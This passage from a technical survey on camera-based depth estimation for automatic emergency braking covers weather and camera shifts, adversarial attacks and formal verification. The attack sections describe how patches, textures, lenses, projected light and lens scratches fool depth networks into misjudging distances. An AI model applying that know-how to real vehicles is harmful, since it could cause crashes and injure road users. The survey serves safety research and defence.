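MapAnything looks best overall because, as the averages imply, only about 2 percent of the measured points lay beyond 100 m. UniDAC would be the better choice on a motorway, where the obstacle that matters may well be 150 m away. The ranking depends on how often each distance occurs, and therefore on Q.

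All three models estimated distant points as too near, starting somewhere between 75 and 125 m. This error leads to false braking. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s and the network estimates that a stopped car 120 m ahead is only 60 m away, the system would brake hard at once. Since the car needs 62 m to stop in the earlier example, it would stop 58 m short of the other car. Schwarzkopf and colleagues attribute the error to the shortage of distant points in the training data, which is plausible, but they did not test this by retraining a model with more of them. Stereo cameras did much better, with the best stereo method having an error of 13.1 percent below 100 m and 17.9 percent beyond 200 m.

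When a network encounters an unfamiliar object, it may estimate the shape of a more common one instead. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) built 38 computer-generated scenes and made nearly 14,000 variations of them, changing one thing at a time. They also made a few odd objects by hand. When they added a bump to a desk, one of the leading models, UniDepthV2, estimated the desk as completely flat. Another, DepthPro, detected the bump but got its size wrong. When they placed thin bars in front of a chair, Depth Anything V2 estimated the seat as nearly vertical.

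None of the scenes contained traffic, but a ladder sticking out 2 m behind a van would pose a similar problem. A network that placed the ladder at the same distance as the back of the van would overestimate the distance to the nearest point by 2 m. A car that then braked at 8 m/s², as late as possible to avoid the van, would hit the ladder at 5.7 m/s.

The nine models that Nugent and colleagues tested were less sensitive to lighting than the night results would suggest. On a measure of how much the error varied, lighting changes scored 0.18, compared with 0.42 for rotating the image and 0.55 for changing the focal length while keeping the object the same size. The lighting tests did not reproduce the noise and blur of a car camera at night, which probably explains part of the difference.

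### A different camera or mounting

A car's distance is Z = fW/w, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the car's real width and w is its width in the image in pixels. Suppose a network has learned car sizes from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a carmaker fits a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels. Every car then looks 20 percent smaller, so the network overestimates its distance by 25 percent and places a car 40 m away at 50 m.

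Mounting height matters because networks rely on an object's vertical position. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, describe this with a simple model in which the estimated distance falls in a straight line as the object appears lower in the image:

Ẑ = Z_max − βy

Here y is the number of pixels below the horizon and β is a positive constant. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at distance Z down the image by fΔH/Z pixels, so the distance estimate falls by βfΔH/Z and becomes too short. Lowering the camera makes the estimate too long, so a network trained on images from a tall van would tend to make a low sports car brake late.

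They tested this in the CARLA simulator with a network trained on images from only one camera height. Raising the camera by 0.76 m made the network's distance estimates 0.63 m too short on average, and lowering it by 0.70 m made them 0.53 m too long. With the higher camera, the network's detection score, which counts a detection only if the estimated three-dimensional box overlaps the true box by at least 70 percent, fell from 53.8 to 7.2. Replacing the estimated distances with the true ones raised the score to 39.0, more than correcting any other single quantity did.

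The collapse in the score exaggerates the danger to a braking system. A box around a car 4 m long fails the overlap test if it is only 0.71 m too near or too far, even if it is otherwise correct. However, an average error of half a metre can include much larger errors on individual cars.

Moving a network from one dataset to another changes the camera, the roads and the weather together. Guo and colleagues tested a network trained on KITTI that had a mean relative error of 5 percent on KITTI's test images. On their own images, the error was about 60 percent, and two networks of quite different design did equally badly. When the same architecture was trained on nuScenes, its error rose from 5 to 49 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that the KITTI networks had learned the camera of one recording car and the geometry of the roads it drove in Karlsruhe. The experiment does not show how much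 of the increase in error came from the change of camera alone.

Large pretrained models did better on these images, though not uniformly. In normal conditions, UniDepth v2 placed 65 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 89 percent for the best network trained on the new data. A version of Depth Anything V2 fine-tuned on KITTI placed only 5 percent within that range. Tuning a broadly trained model to one camera can apparently remove much of the benefit of its broad training.

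### What changes in training can achieve

The most effective remedy is to collect training data in the new conditions. Other methods try to avoid that expense. The table gives measured gains, but only the nuScenes rows can be compared with each other, because their error figures exclude errors in scale.

| Change in training | Test | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new dataset instead of KITTI | ROVR | 59% | 18% |
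| A broadly trained model instead of an earlier weather specialist | nuScenes, night | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Adding artificially degraded images | nuScenes, night | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| Also matching the network's internal values for clean and degraded copies | nuScenes, night | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Also reconstructing the clean image | nuScenes, night | 14.8% | 14.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that early depth networks generalised poorly outside their training domain, and that the latest ones are trained on tens of millions of images. The second row of the table compares Depth Anything V2, which was trained on broad data, with robustdepth, a method designed for bad weather. Depth Anything V2 also did better in rain, by 12.5 to 16.7 percent, but the two performed almost equally in fog. They differ in more than their training data, so the gain only roughly indicates how much wider data helps.

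Training on a wide range of data also makes it harder to find a fair test. *Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (2026) leaves the Metric3D models out of one comparison because their training data included DrivingStereo, the dataset that supplied the test images. Broad training has not stopped models from failing on the same images, either. Jiang and colleagues found that 42 percent of all failures occurred on the 7.3 percent of images that most of the models got wrong, usually in the same direction. A second depth network would therefore often be a poor check on the first.

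**Augmentation** means altering training images while keeping the known distances. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) describes an influential method. Software turns a clear daytime image into a night or rain scene, the network estimates depth from the altered image, and training corrects the estimate using the original. Zhang and colleagues darkened and added noise to a copy of every training image, and sometimes added fog, snow or blur.

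The gains vary widely. *Learning Depth from Past Selves* (2025) reports a relative error 38 percent below its baseline on a version of KITTI with added weather, and lower errors than the baseline on six other datasets. But DepthAnything-AC, a version of Depth Anything V2 trained with heavy augmentation, reduced the error on nuScenes at night only from 20.0 to 19.8 percent, and showed no improvement in rain or fog. Large models may already have learned much of what they could learn from simple image effects.

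Kumar and colleagues corrected for a change in camera height by averaging two distances, one from the network and one from the road-plane formula with the new height entered. With the higher camera, the network's distances were too short and the formula's were too long, so the average error of the combined estimate was close to zero. The detection score rose from 7.2 to 27.3, but a network trained at the new height scored 62.3. When the network learned how to weight the two distances, the score was only 9.5, because the learned weights suited the training height.

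The mathematical argument for the opposite errors is weaker than the measurements. When a camera is H + ΔH above a flat road, the point where an obstacle touches the road appears f(H + ΔH)/Z pixels below the horizon. The road-plane formula then returns exactly Z, so there is no error to cancel. The derivation predicts an error because it drops a term that is not small. The measured error probably arose because the network misplaced the contact point, and another network might misplace it differently. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which includes the same work, acknowledges that the method does not fully solve the problem.

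### From simulated images to real roads

A simulator can produce any weather and gives the exact distance for every pixel, whereas lidar gave a usable distance for only 2 to 3 percent of pixels in the images that Guo and colleagues collected. But a simulator's images differ from a camera's in texture, noise and the behaviour of light, and its streets contain only what someone put there. For a network trained in CARLA, P is the distribution of simulated images, and images from any real road come from a shifted distribution Q. The 0.56 m average error that Cai and Koutsoukos measured is therefore not an estimate of the error in a real car, even in dry weather.

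The gap has narrowed. Zhang and colleagues started with a large image-editing model and trained it on about 59,000 synthetic images, most of them of rooms, and 20,000 real images of city streets. Its error was 6.3 percent on KITTI, which it had not been trained on. The test was a little easier than it looks, because one of the synthetic datasets, Virtual KITTI, recreates some of KITTI's streets.

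Performance in artificial conditions is still an unreliable guide to performance in real ones. The paper's model beat Depth Anything V2 by only 0.4 percentage points on artificially darkened images, but by 5.5 and 6.9 points on real night images. On images with artificial snow, Depth Anything V2 did better.

Domain adaptation tries to make a network trained on synthetic images work on real ones without needing distance labels for the real images. Developers first train the network on labelled synthetic images, then adjust it using unlabelled real ones so that its internal values are similar for both. They often do this with a second network trained to tell the two sets of values apart. *AdaDepth* (2018) used this approach to adapt a network from Virtual KITTI to real scenes, with an added constraint to preserve information about the scene's content.

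This constraint matters because matching everything can do harm. In *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure Priors* (2025), matching the network's internal values across conditions made night and rain results significantly worse than no matching. Matching only information about motion and structure improved them. The method then adapts to real images by giving more weight to regions where a daytime estimate and one from the synthetic training agree. At night, the two estimates agreed well nearby but poorly in dark, distant areas, so the network learns least about the areas where a car at speed most needs an early and accurate distance estimate.

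### Conditions that nobody anticipated

Each of these methods replaces P with a broader distribution, and engineers have to choose what it includes. They can add fog to training images only if they have thought of fog, and domain adaptation needs images of the new conditions. If Cai and Koutsoukos had trained their network with the full range of simulated rain, it might well have stopped the car in the illustrated run. That training would not have prepared it for muddy spray from a lorry, because the rain setting does not produce such spray.

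Adding cases one at a time still reduces risk, since common conditions make up most driving. But a large fleet will encounter rare conditions often. If a rare scene occurs once every 10 million km, a fleet of a million cars that each drive 10,000 km a year will encounter it about 1,000 times a year.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner list failure to detect objects in unseen conditions as a hazard that can cause fatal injuries. They recommend augmentation and retraining, as well as estimating the network's uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. They rate the feasibility of an attack with an unseen object as only medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity offers less protection against an attack than against a chance encounter, because an attacker can choose an object that the network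 handles badly and put it in the road.

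## Deliberate manipulation of distance estimates

An attacker searches for the change to an image that causes the largest error, whereas rain and darkness change images regardless of how the network will respond. Bad weather does harm by raising the average error in use, R_Q, and a rare image adds little to that average. An attacker needs only one image or object that causes a large error, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

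Let f(x) be the distance that the network estimates from the image x, δ a set of changes to the pixel values, and Z* the false distance that the attacker wants. The attacker then has to solve

minimise |f(x + δ) − Z*| over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε keeps the changes too small to notice. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights on fixed images, an attack adjusts the image and leaves the weights fixed.

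Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large error in estimated distance if they all push the estimate the same way. Suppose a small change in pixel value i changes the estimate by gᵢ times as much. Raising the values with a positive gᵢ by ε and lowering the others by ε increases the estimate by ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random noise of the same size, some changes raise the estimate and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. If all n sensitivities have the same size, the coordinated change moves the estimate √n times as far as typical noise does. A colour image of 321 × 929 pixels has about 895,000 values, so √n is about 950. Real networks are more sensitive to some values than to others, which makes the advantage smaller, but a network can still tolerate random noise well and be easy to attack.

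### Access to the car and knowledge of the network

A digital attack changes the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) attacked four networks this way using KITTI driving images. They chose cars, riders and pedestrians less than 50 m away and set the target distance, Z*, to 100 m. The estimated distances rose to three or four times the true ones, for example from 20 m to 80 m. The researchers measured only the depth map and did not test a vehicle or its brakes. On the road, an attacker would have to break into the electronics between the camera and the network, and could then probably falsify the distance or the brake command directly.

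A physical attack changes an object, the light or the camera itself. The change has to work from many distances and angles, and use only colours that a printer can reproduce. Attackers therefore usually optimise the average effect over many random variations in size, angle and brightness, rather than for a single image.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network and can calculate the sensitivities gᵢ. In a black-box attack, the attacker has limited knowledge and has to try inputs and observe the outputs, or attack a substitute network and hope the result carries over. Limited knowledge seems more realistic for production cars, whose makers rarely publish their networks. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* nevertheless assumes full knowledge, on the grounds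 that an attacker could buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer it.

### Patches, textures, lenses and light

A printed patch covers only part of a car, but it can change the distance estimate for the rest, because each value in a network's later layers depends on a wide area of the image. *APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes patches designed to exploit this and reports a mean error of more than 14 m, with up to 99 percent of the target affected. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch whose shape and position were also optimised. In edited images, it caused a mean error of 19.2 m, compared with 16.7 m for the earlier design.

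They then printed patches and photographed a real car 7 m from the camera. The distance errors exceeded 7 m, which they note is roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph (11.2 m/s). If the estimate were still 7 m too long when emergency braking at 8 m/s² had to begin, a car travelling at that speed would barely slow before hitting the obstacle at 10.6 m/s (u = √(2ae)). However, the experiment produced only depth maps and did not test braking. Strong light, rain and snow also made the patches less effective because the camera captured less of the pattern.

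In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Lin and colleagues covered the whole vehicle with a repeating texture. The table gives the mean error in metres for simulated vehicles in CARLA.

| Network | Ordinary paint | Random colours | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 1.25 | 3.07 | 12.75 |
| Depthhints | 1.12 | 2.83 | 10.31 |
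| Manydepth | 0.82 | 1.09 | 6.78 |
| Robustdepth | 0.13 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

For a physical test, they stuck the texture on a 1:24 model car and photographed it with a phone. Monodepth2's error was again above 10 m. A 1:24 model 0.4 m away looks as large as a real car 9.6 m away, so this is a fair test of the pattern at short range, but not of the effects of dirt, motion or a real car's paintwork. Most of the attacks that Zheng and colleagues compared worked best within 9 m. A car braking at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance only from speeds up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). At 20 m/s, it has to start braking 25 m away, where the texture would probably have less effect.

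An attacker can distort distance estimates with a lens without knowing anything about the network. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, mounted lenses in front of a phone camera and the camera of a prototype autonomous vehicle. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, while a convex lens can make them look larger and nearer. From Z = fW/w, a lens that shrinks the image by 10 percent makes the estimated distance 11 percent too long. The paper reports average error rates in estimated depth of 11 percent for concave lenses and 30 percent for convex ones.

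Attacks that use projected light leave no trace on the object. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (December 2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected patterns onto furniture in a 1:12 model of a room. They optimised the patterns using only the depth-estimation network's outputs, and tried each one on the physical scene because patterns optimised in a simulator worked much less well when projected. Depth Anything V2 then estimated that most of a locker was as far away as the wall behind it. The experiment included no car or road, and the light was plainly visible.

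The most recent of these attacks uses scratches on a camera's lens or cover. Bright light hitting a scratch produces a streak across the image. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) optimised scratches in software on 892 images from nuScenes. Depending on the network, target vehicles appeared up to 32 percent nearer or 36 percent farther away. They also engraved real covers, mounted them on stationary cameras and drove a full-size SUV towards them. In the strongest case, the SUV's estimated distance rose from about 20 m with a clean cover to about 26 m with a scratched one.

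He and colleagues did not measure braking, and the largest effects on the nuScenes images occurred only when headlights shone at the camera. A car ahead in the same lane shows its tail lights, so the results may apply less to the rear-end crashes that AEB mainly targets. Daytime reflections also triggered the streaks, but shifted the distance estimates on the nuScenes images by only 5 to 20 percent. The shift from 20 m to 26 m with the real SUV, however, happened in daylight.

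### From a wrong distance to a wrong braking decision

Attacks cause missed braking by hiding an obstacle or making it seem farther away, and false braking by making an obstacle seem nearer or creating one that does not exist. Zhao and colleagues tried both directions with their patches and found it easier to make a car appear closer in the depth map than farther away. They considered making it appear farther away more dangerous, but that ranking may not hold for a following driver, who has to react to sudden braking for no visible reason.

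Whether an error is proportional or fixed matters as well as its direction. A lens that makes every distance 11 percent too long can still leave the time to collision correct, like the 10 percent overestimate described earlier. Adding a fixed number of metres is much worse. A car that is 10 m from the vehicle ahead and closing at 5 m/s has 2 s before impact. If an attack adds 38 m to the distance, the system calculates 48/5 = 9.6 s and does not brake.

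*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tests errors of this size in a complete control loop, running the driver-assistance software OpenPilot in a driving simulator. The simulation added 10 to 38 m directly to the network's distance output instead of showing the network a patch, using values from earlier attacks. Without emergency braking or a driver's intervention, all 120 runs ended in an accident.

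| Emergency braking | Simulated driver | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brakes or steers after 2.5 s | 40% |
| Uses the falsified distance | None | 19% |
| Uses the falsified distance | Brakes or steers after 2.5 s, with limits on commands | 51% |
| Uses an independent sensor | None | 100% |

Emergency braking gave little protection when it relied on the same falsified distance. The test assumes that the attack on the network succeeded, so it does not estimate how often a real patch would cause a crash.

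Stereo cameras are harder to deceive, because paint cannot change how far an object really shifts between the two images. A painted pattern has to make the network match the wrong points. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, developed a texture that makes a vehicle's estimated depth blend into that of the background. In tests, a full driving system failed to avoid the textured vehicle in 62 to 76 percent of episodes, depending on the stereo network, compared with 4 to 17 percent for earlier flat patches and none for a random texture.

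Other attacks have little effect once a car is moving, because the false signal does not last. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) disguised a stop-sign pattern as a flower on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in 10 runs, and neither did two who stood still. When two pedestrians each wore half the pattern and walked alongside the car, it stopped in up to half of the runs. The attack targeted sign recognition rather than distance estimation, but a braking system that waits for several consecutive frames would be similarly hard to trigger with a brief error.

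Tests in full-size moving cars are rare. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian. The detector found the person reliably when they held blank paper, but failed completely when they wore a patch printed on an A4 sheet. The test measured only the detector's output, but a system that brakes only for detected obstacles would fail to brake in this case, whatever the distance estimate.

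The evidence from production cars concerns false objects and signs more than distance. In one experiment, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X travelling at 18 mph with cruise control on. The car slowed to 14 mph, even though its radar should have detected nothing there. The braking may have come from the car's driver-assistance software rather than a separate AEB function. UC Irvine (2025) describes a large test of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands, in which cheap attacks hid signs from some cars and made others detect signs that did not exist. It lists unintended emergency braking among the possible results. Neither test shows whether someone can make a production car's AEB misjudge the distance to a real obstacle and brake too late.

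### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training searches for image changes that increase the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Zhao and colleagues tried their patches on a distance network that other researchers had hardened against attack. The patches had less effect, but the network made considerable errors on unaltered images. They show this with example depth maps and give no average, so the size of the loss of accuracy is uncertain. Some loss is plausible because a network that learns to ignore small details may also ignore the few pixels that reveal a distant car.

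Filtering the image first has a similar drawback. Zhao and colleagues tried compression, coarser colours, added noise and a median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In most cases the patches still caused errors of more than 10 m. The blur reduced the patches' effect considerably, but it also worsened the estimates for unaltered images.

Training for bad weather may be a cheaper defence. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the optimised texture caused an error of 12.75 m in Monodepth2 but only 2.24 m in Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad weather. They attribute the difference to that training, but the networks also differ in other ways, and an attacker who targeted Robustdepth might cause a larger error.

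A certified bound is a proved limit on how far the estimate can move for any change within ε. For example, if a unit adds two pixel values with weights 2 and −1, and each value can change by at most 0.01, the result can change by at most 0.03. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives a limit for the estimated distance. If that limit is 2 m, a system could rule out missed braking from such changes by braking 2 m earlier, but it would then brake early on every approach.

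The simple calculation gives very loose limits for deep networks because it assumes the worst case for every unit at once. Wang, Huang and Zhu, whose error margin for a small distance network is described above, developed a more efficient way to calculate limits. Even a tight limit covers only the changes it was calculated for. A patch can turn a black pixel white, and a lens moves the whole image, so neither stays within a small ε.

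Checking sensors against each other is the defense with the strongest experimental support. In the OpenPilot simulation, emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident when the attack falsified only the distance. When the attack falsified the car's steering path, alone or together with the distance, emergency braking prevented only 41 to 42 percent of accidents, since it is not designed to keep a car in its lane. The simulation assumed that the independent sensor was always right, but researchers have also attacked radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors. He et al. cite a 3D-printed object built to deceive a camera and a lidar together.

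The effect of an attack also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If it brakes only when both the camera and the radar detect an obstacle, an attacker can prevent braking by hiding the obstacle from either one. The radar-guided system described earlier works this way, so a patch that made the camera check fail would keep it from braking. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can cause false braking by deceiving just one of them. An independent distance measurement therefore protects best when the designers have also decided what the car should do when the sensors disagree.

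### Whether such attacks matter on real roads

These attacks seem unlikely in practice. The researchers who projected the pedestrian wrote, as quoted by the news site Security Affairs, that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild because attackers risk exposing themselves. They argued that mounting the projector on a drone would reduce that risk. An attack can also require extensive preparation. Kusakabe and colleagues' attack on Depth Anything V2 ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns each, or 54,400 projections onto a static scene. Someone who wants to cause a crash has easier methods, such as dropping an object on the road.

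However, the attacks carry different risks. Lenses and scratches require access to the car and affect only that car, whereas a patch or texture could affect every passing car with a vulnerable network. The absence of reported attacks is also weaker evidence that scratch attacks have not happened than that projected-light attacks have not, because an investigator could easily mistake a deliberate scratch for ordinary wear.

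The other view is that attacks reveal weaknesses that matter even if nobody exploits them. Placing a lens in front of the camera has the same effect as switching to a camera with a different focal length, which a carmaker might do for ordinary reasons. He and colleagues describe an earlier attack that disguised a patch as a road marking to exploit depth networks' heavy reliance on the road surface. Van Dijk and de Croon had found the same reliance by moving cars up and down in photographs. An unusual road surface could presumably cause errors too, even if nobody had tampered with it.

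Random damage gives a better measure of accidental risk. Random scratches shifted one network's estimates at night by an average of 6.2 percent, making vehicles seem farther away. If a car needs 25 m to stop, that error delays braking by about 1.5 m and leads to an impact at nearly 5 m/s. The optimised scratches shifted the same network's estimates by 35.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues' textures show a similar gap, with an error of 3.07 m for random colours and 12.75 m for the optimised pattern. Attack results therefore greatly overstate the effect of ordinary wear or unusual paint, but that effect can still be large enough to cause a collision.

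The evidence is mixed on whether resistance to attack predicts resistance to accidental disturbances. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the four networks ranked in the same order for ordinary paint, random colours and the optimised texture. In He and colleagues' tests at night, the network most affected by random scratches was least affected by optimised ones. A carmaker concerned about worn lenses would do better to test ordinary scratches directly.

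## Searching for failures and proving safety in the braking loop

No test programme can cover every image that a braking camera might record. A colour picture of 1,000 × 600 pixels holds 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so 256^1,800,000 different pictures are possible, and the camera could record each one at many combinations of speed and distance. Engineers can respond with falsification or formal verification. Falsification is a systematic search for a case in which the system breaks its safety requirement. If the search finds no crash, one may still be possible. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no crash can happen under stated assumptions. A proof applies only to cases that meet those assumptions, but it covers all of them, including rare ones.

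### Searching where the classifier matters

Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures in the second of their two systems. In this system, a network reports whether a camera image contains a car, and radar takes over from the network below 30 m. The simulated car approached a stopped one, starting at up to 40 mph (17.9 m/s) and up to 60 m away. The system was required to keep the distance between the cars above zero at all times.

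They made the search manageable by leaving the pictures out at first. They mapped the starting speeds and distances twice, once with an imaginary classifier that was always right and once with one that was always wrong. Let S⁺ be the set of starting states from which the car stops safely with the perfect classifier, and S⁻ the set from which it stops safely with the always-wrong one. The real classifier can decide the outcome only in

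S⁺ \ S⁻

which means the states in S⁺ but not in S⁻. Outside this "region of uncertainty", the car either crashes even with perfect vision or stops even with none. The shortcut works here because missing a stopped car in every frame is the worst thing the classifier can do.

They then generated pictures, but only for distances in that region. They described each picture by three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two well-known image classifiers, on 1,000 combinations chosen to cover the space more evenly than random sampling does. They then interpolated between the results to map where each network would miss the car. The AlexNet map mispredicted the network's output in 8.7 percent of 300 random checks, which is accurate enough to guide a search. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed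 one in the middle of the road.

The last step put these pictures back into the driving simulation. The search tool scores each run by the smallest distance between the simulated car and the obstacle, so a negative score means the car drove through it.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
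| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

The network failed to detect the car in all six cases, but only three ended in a crash. In the 27 mph case, just moving the pictured car from the middle of the road to one side changed the outcome from a crash to a stop 9.1 m short.

The controller probably contributed to these crashes along with the classifier. A car at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking at only 2.1 m/s², so a controller that braked firmly on the radar signal would have avoided the collisions without the camera.

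The search covers only the variations that someone chose to include, and three numbers cannot describe snow, a trailer or a dirty lens. Dreossi and colleagues do not expect to prove safety for systems like this, which have some parts that cannot be inspected. The search produces a list of reproducible crashes that engineers can fix and turn into scenario tests in a safety case.

### Proving safety with an error budget

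A proof can sidestep the question of which images are possible by starting from the controller. Engineers first work out how large an error in distance the controller can tolerate, and then try to show that the network's error stays below that limit. Wang and colleagues did this for a small simulated car that follows another. The car had to keep its distance between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed between 0.1 and 0.7, presumably in metres and metres per second, while the car ahead varied its speed between 0.2 and 0.6. Ten times a second, a five-layer network estimated the distance from an image of 24 × 48 pixels, and the controller set the acceleration to

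u = 0.3617 (d̂ − 1.2) − 0.8582 (v − 0.4)

where d̂ is the estimated distance and v the car's speed. An error of e metres in d̂ therefore changes the acceleration by 0.3617e, or about 0.05 m/s² for an error of 0.14 m.

They then looked for an invariant set, a group of distances and speeds that the car cannot leave. From every state in the set, the next state must also be in it, for anything the car ahead does within its range and any distance error up to a limit. If the whole set lies within the safety limits, a car that starts in it stays safe indefinitely. The calculation succeeded for errors of up to ±0.14 m.

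To show that the network stays within this budget, they split its error into the error on an ordinary image and the extra change when each pixel value shifts by up to 2/255 of its range. The largest error on ordinary images in their dataset was 0.0730 m, and they proved that the extra change could not exceed 0.0568 m. The total is 0.1298 m, about 1 cm under the budget.

The proof of the second number compares two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the altered image, and tracks the difference between them through every layer. The paper's small worked example shows why this helps. Its network has inputs a and b between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute a + 0.5b and −0.5a + b, and an output that subtracts the second unit from the first, with ReLU applied to every result. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each hidden unit changes by at most 0.15, so the output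 changes by at most 0.3. The exact maximum is 0.2. Calculating only the range of each copy would show that both outputs lie between 0 and 1.5, and therefore only that they differ by at most 1.5.

Exact methods could not handle a network with 64 hidden units in a day, while the approximate method handled one with 5,824 units in three and a half hours. Its limits were almost three times the largest changes that a deliberate attack produced, and the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

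Results from more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving were consistent with the proof. With attacks limited to 2/255, the distance error always stayed within the budget. At 5/255, the error sometimes went outside the budget but the car stayed safe, which suggests that the budget is somewhat stricter than necessary. At 10/255, about 17 percent of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

Only half of the budget is proven, however. The 0.0568 m limit holds for any image whose pixels fall within the stated ranges, including unfamiliar ones. The 0.0730 m figure is not guaranteed for new images, and one with an error of 0.084 m before any alteration, 15 percent above that figure, could break the budget. The proof is also limited to gentle following at walking pace, where the controller has time to recover from a bad estimate.

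### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Proving any property of the whole braking loop requires a mathematical description of the images that can occur at each distance, and nobody has one for real roads. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the camera with a neural network that generates the images. This generator takes a distance and four other numbers, representing everything else that can vary in the scene, and produces a 32 × 32 pixel picture. Such generators are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their pictures from the originals. Verification then asks whether the car is safe for every image the generator can produce instead of every possible image, and that question has a definite answer.

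They applied the method to a version of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated braking system. After each control period Δt, the distance d and the speed v become

d′ = d − vΔt

v′ = v − aΔt

where a is the deceleration. These equations are simple enough to add as a final layer. The generator, the distance network, the brake controller and the car then form one large network whose inputs are the present distance, the present speed and the four extra numbers, and whose outputs are the next distance and speed.

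Analyzing the parts together gives a more precise result. Suppose the distance is between 10.0 and 10.6 m, and the controller brakes at 80 percent of full force at 10.0 m and 60 percent at 10.6 m. An analysis that handles distance and braking separately must allow for braking at only 60 percent from 10.0 m away, although this cannot happen. On an earlier test problem, in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway, the separate analysis produced a final set of reachable positions 175 percent larger than the new method's.

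For the braking car, Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, software calculated bounds on the next distance and speed for all starting points in the cell and all allowed values of the extra numbers. It then recorded every cell that overlapped those bounds. Working backwards from collisions, it marked every cell that might lead to one. The unmarked cells are safe.

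When applied one control period at a time, this procedure could not prove safety from any starting state, even for an almost stationary car 60 m from the obstacle. The grid caused the failure. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers 0.015 m in a 0.05 s control period, which is enough to take it into the next cell if it started at the edge of its own. The analysis then has to assume that the car could be anywhere in the next cell, including its far side. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance 0.6 m per period, equivalent to 12 m/s, and reach the obstacle after 100 periods.

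Cai and colleagues therefore chained two or three control periods into a still larger network and rounded to the grid only at the end. They also tried slower controllers. The results for the convolutional network, arranged by the time between roundings, show how much of the difficulty came from the grid:

| Time between roundings | Control rate and periods chained | Cells proved safe, of 10,000 |
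|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz, 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz, 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz, 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz, 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz, 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz, 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz, 3 | 6,035 |

Some cells cannot be safe, because a fast car close to the obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does. Simulations from 5,000 random starting points in each cell produced crashes in 3,463 cells at 20 Hz, 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. That left 38.7 percent of the grid undecided at 20 Hz, 7.4 percent at 10 Hz and 3.5 percent at 5 Hz.

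The slower controllers were easier to verify but slightly worse at braking. A carmaker that chose the 5 Hz version to make verification easier would accept crashes from more starting states, and a proof for the slow controller does not apply to the fast one.

The largest analysis of the 10 Hz convolutional version took 374 GPU-hours, more than 15 days on one machine. Cai and colleagues also verified a transformer version, which uses colour images. Its generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. At 10 Hz they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8 percent undecided, much the same as before, but this took 3,609 hours, or about 150 days on one machine. They warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation, and a moving lead car would add at least one.

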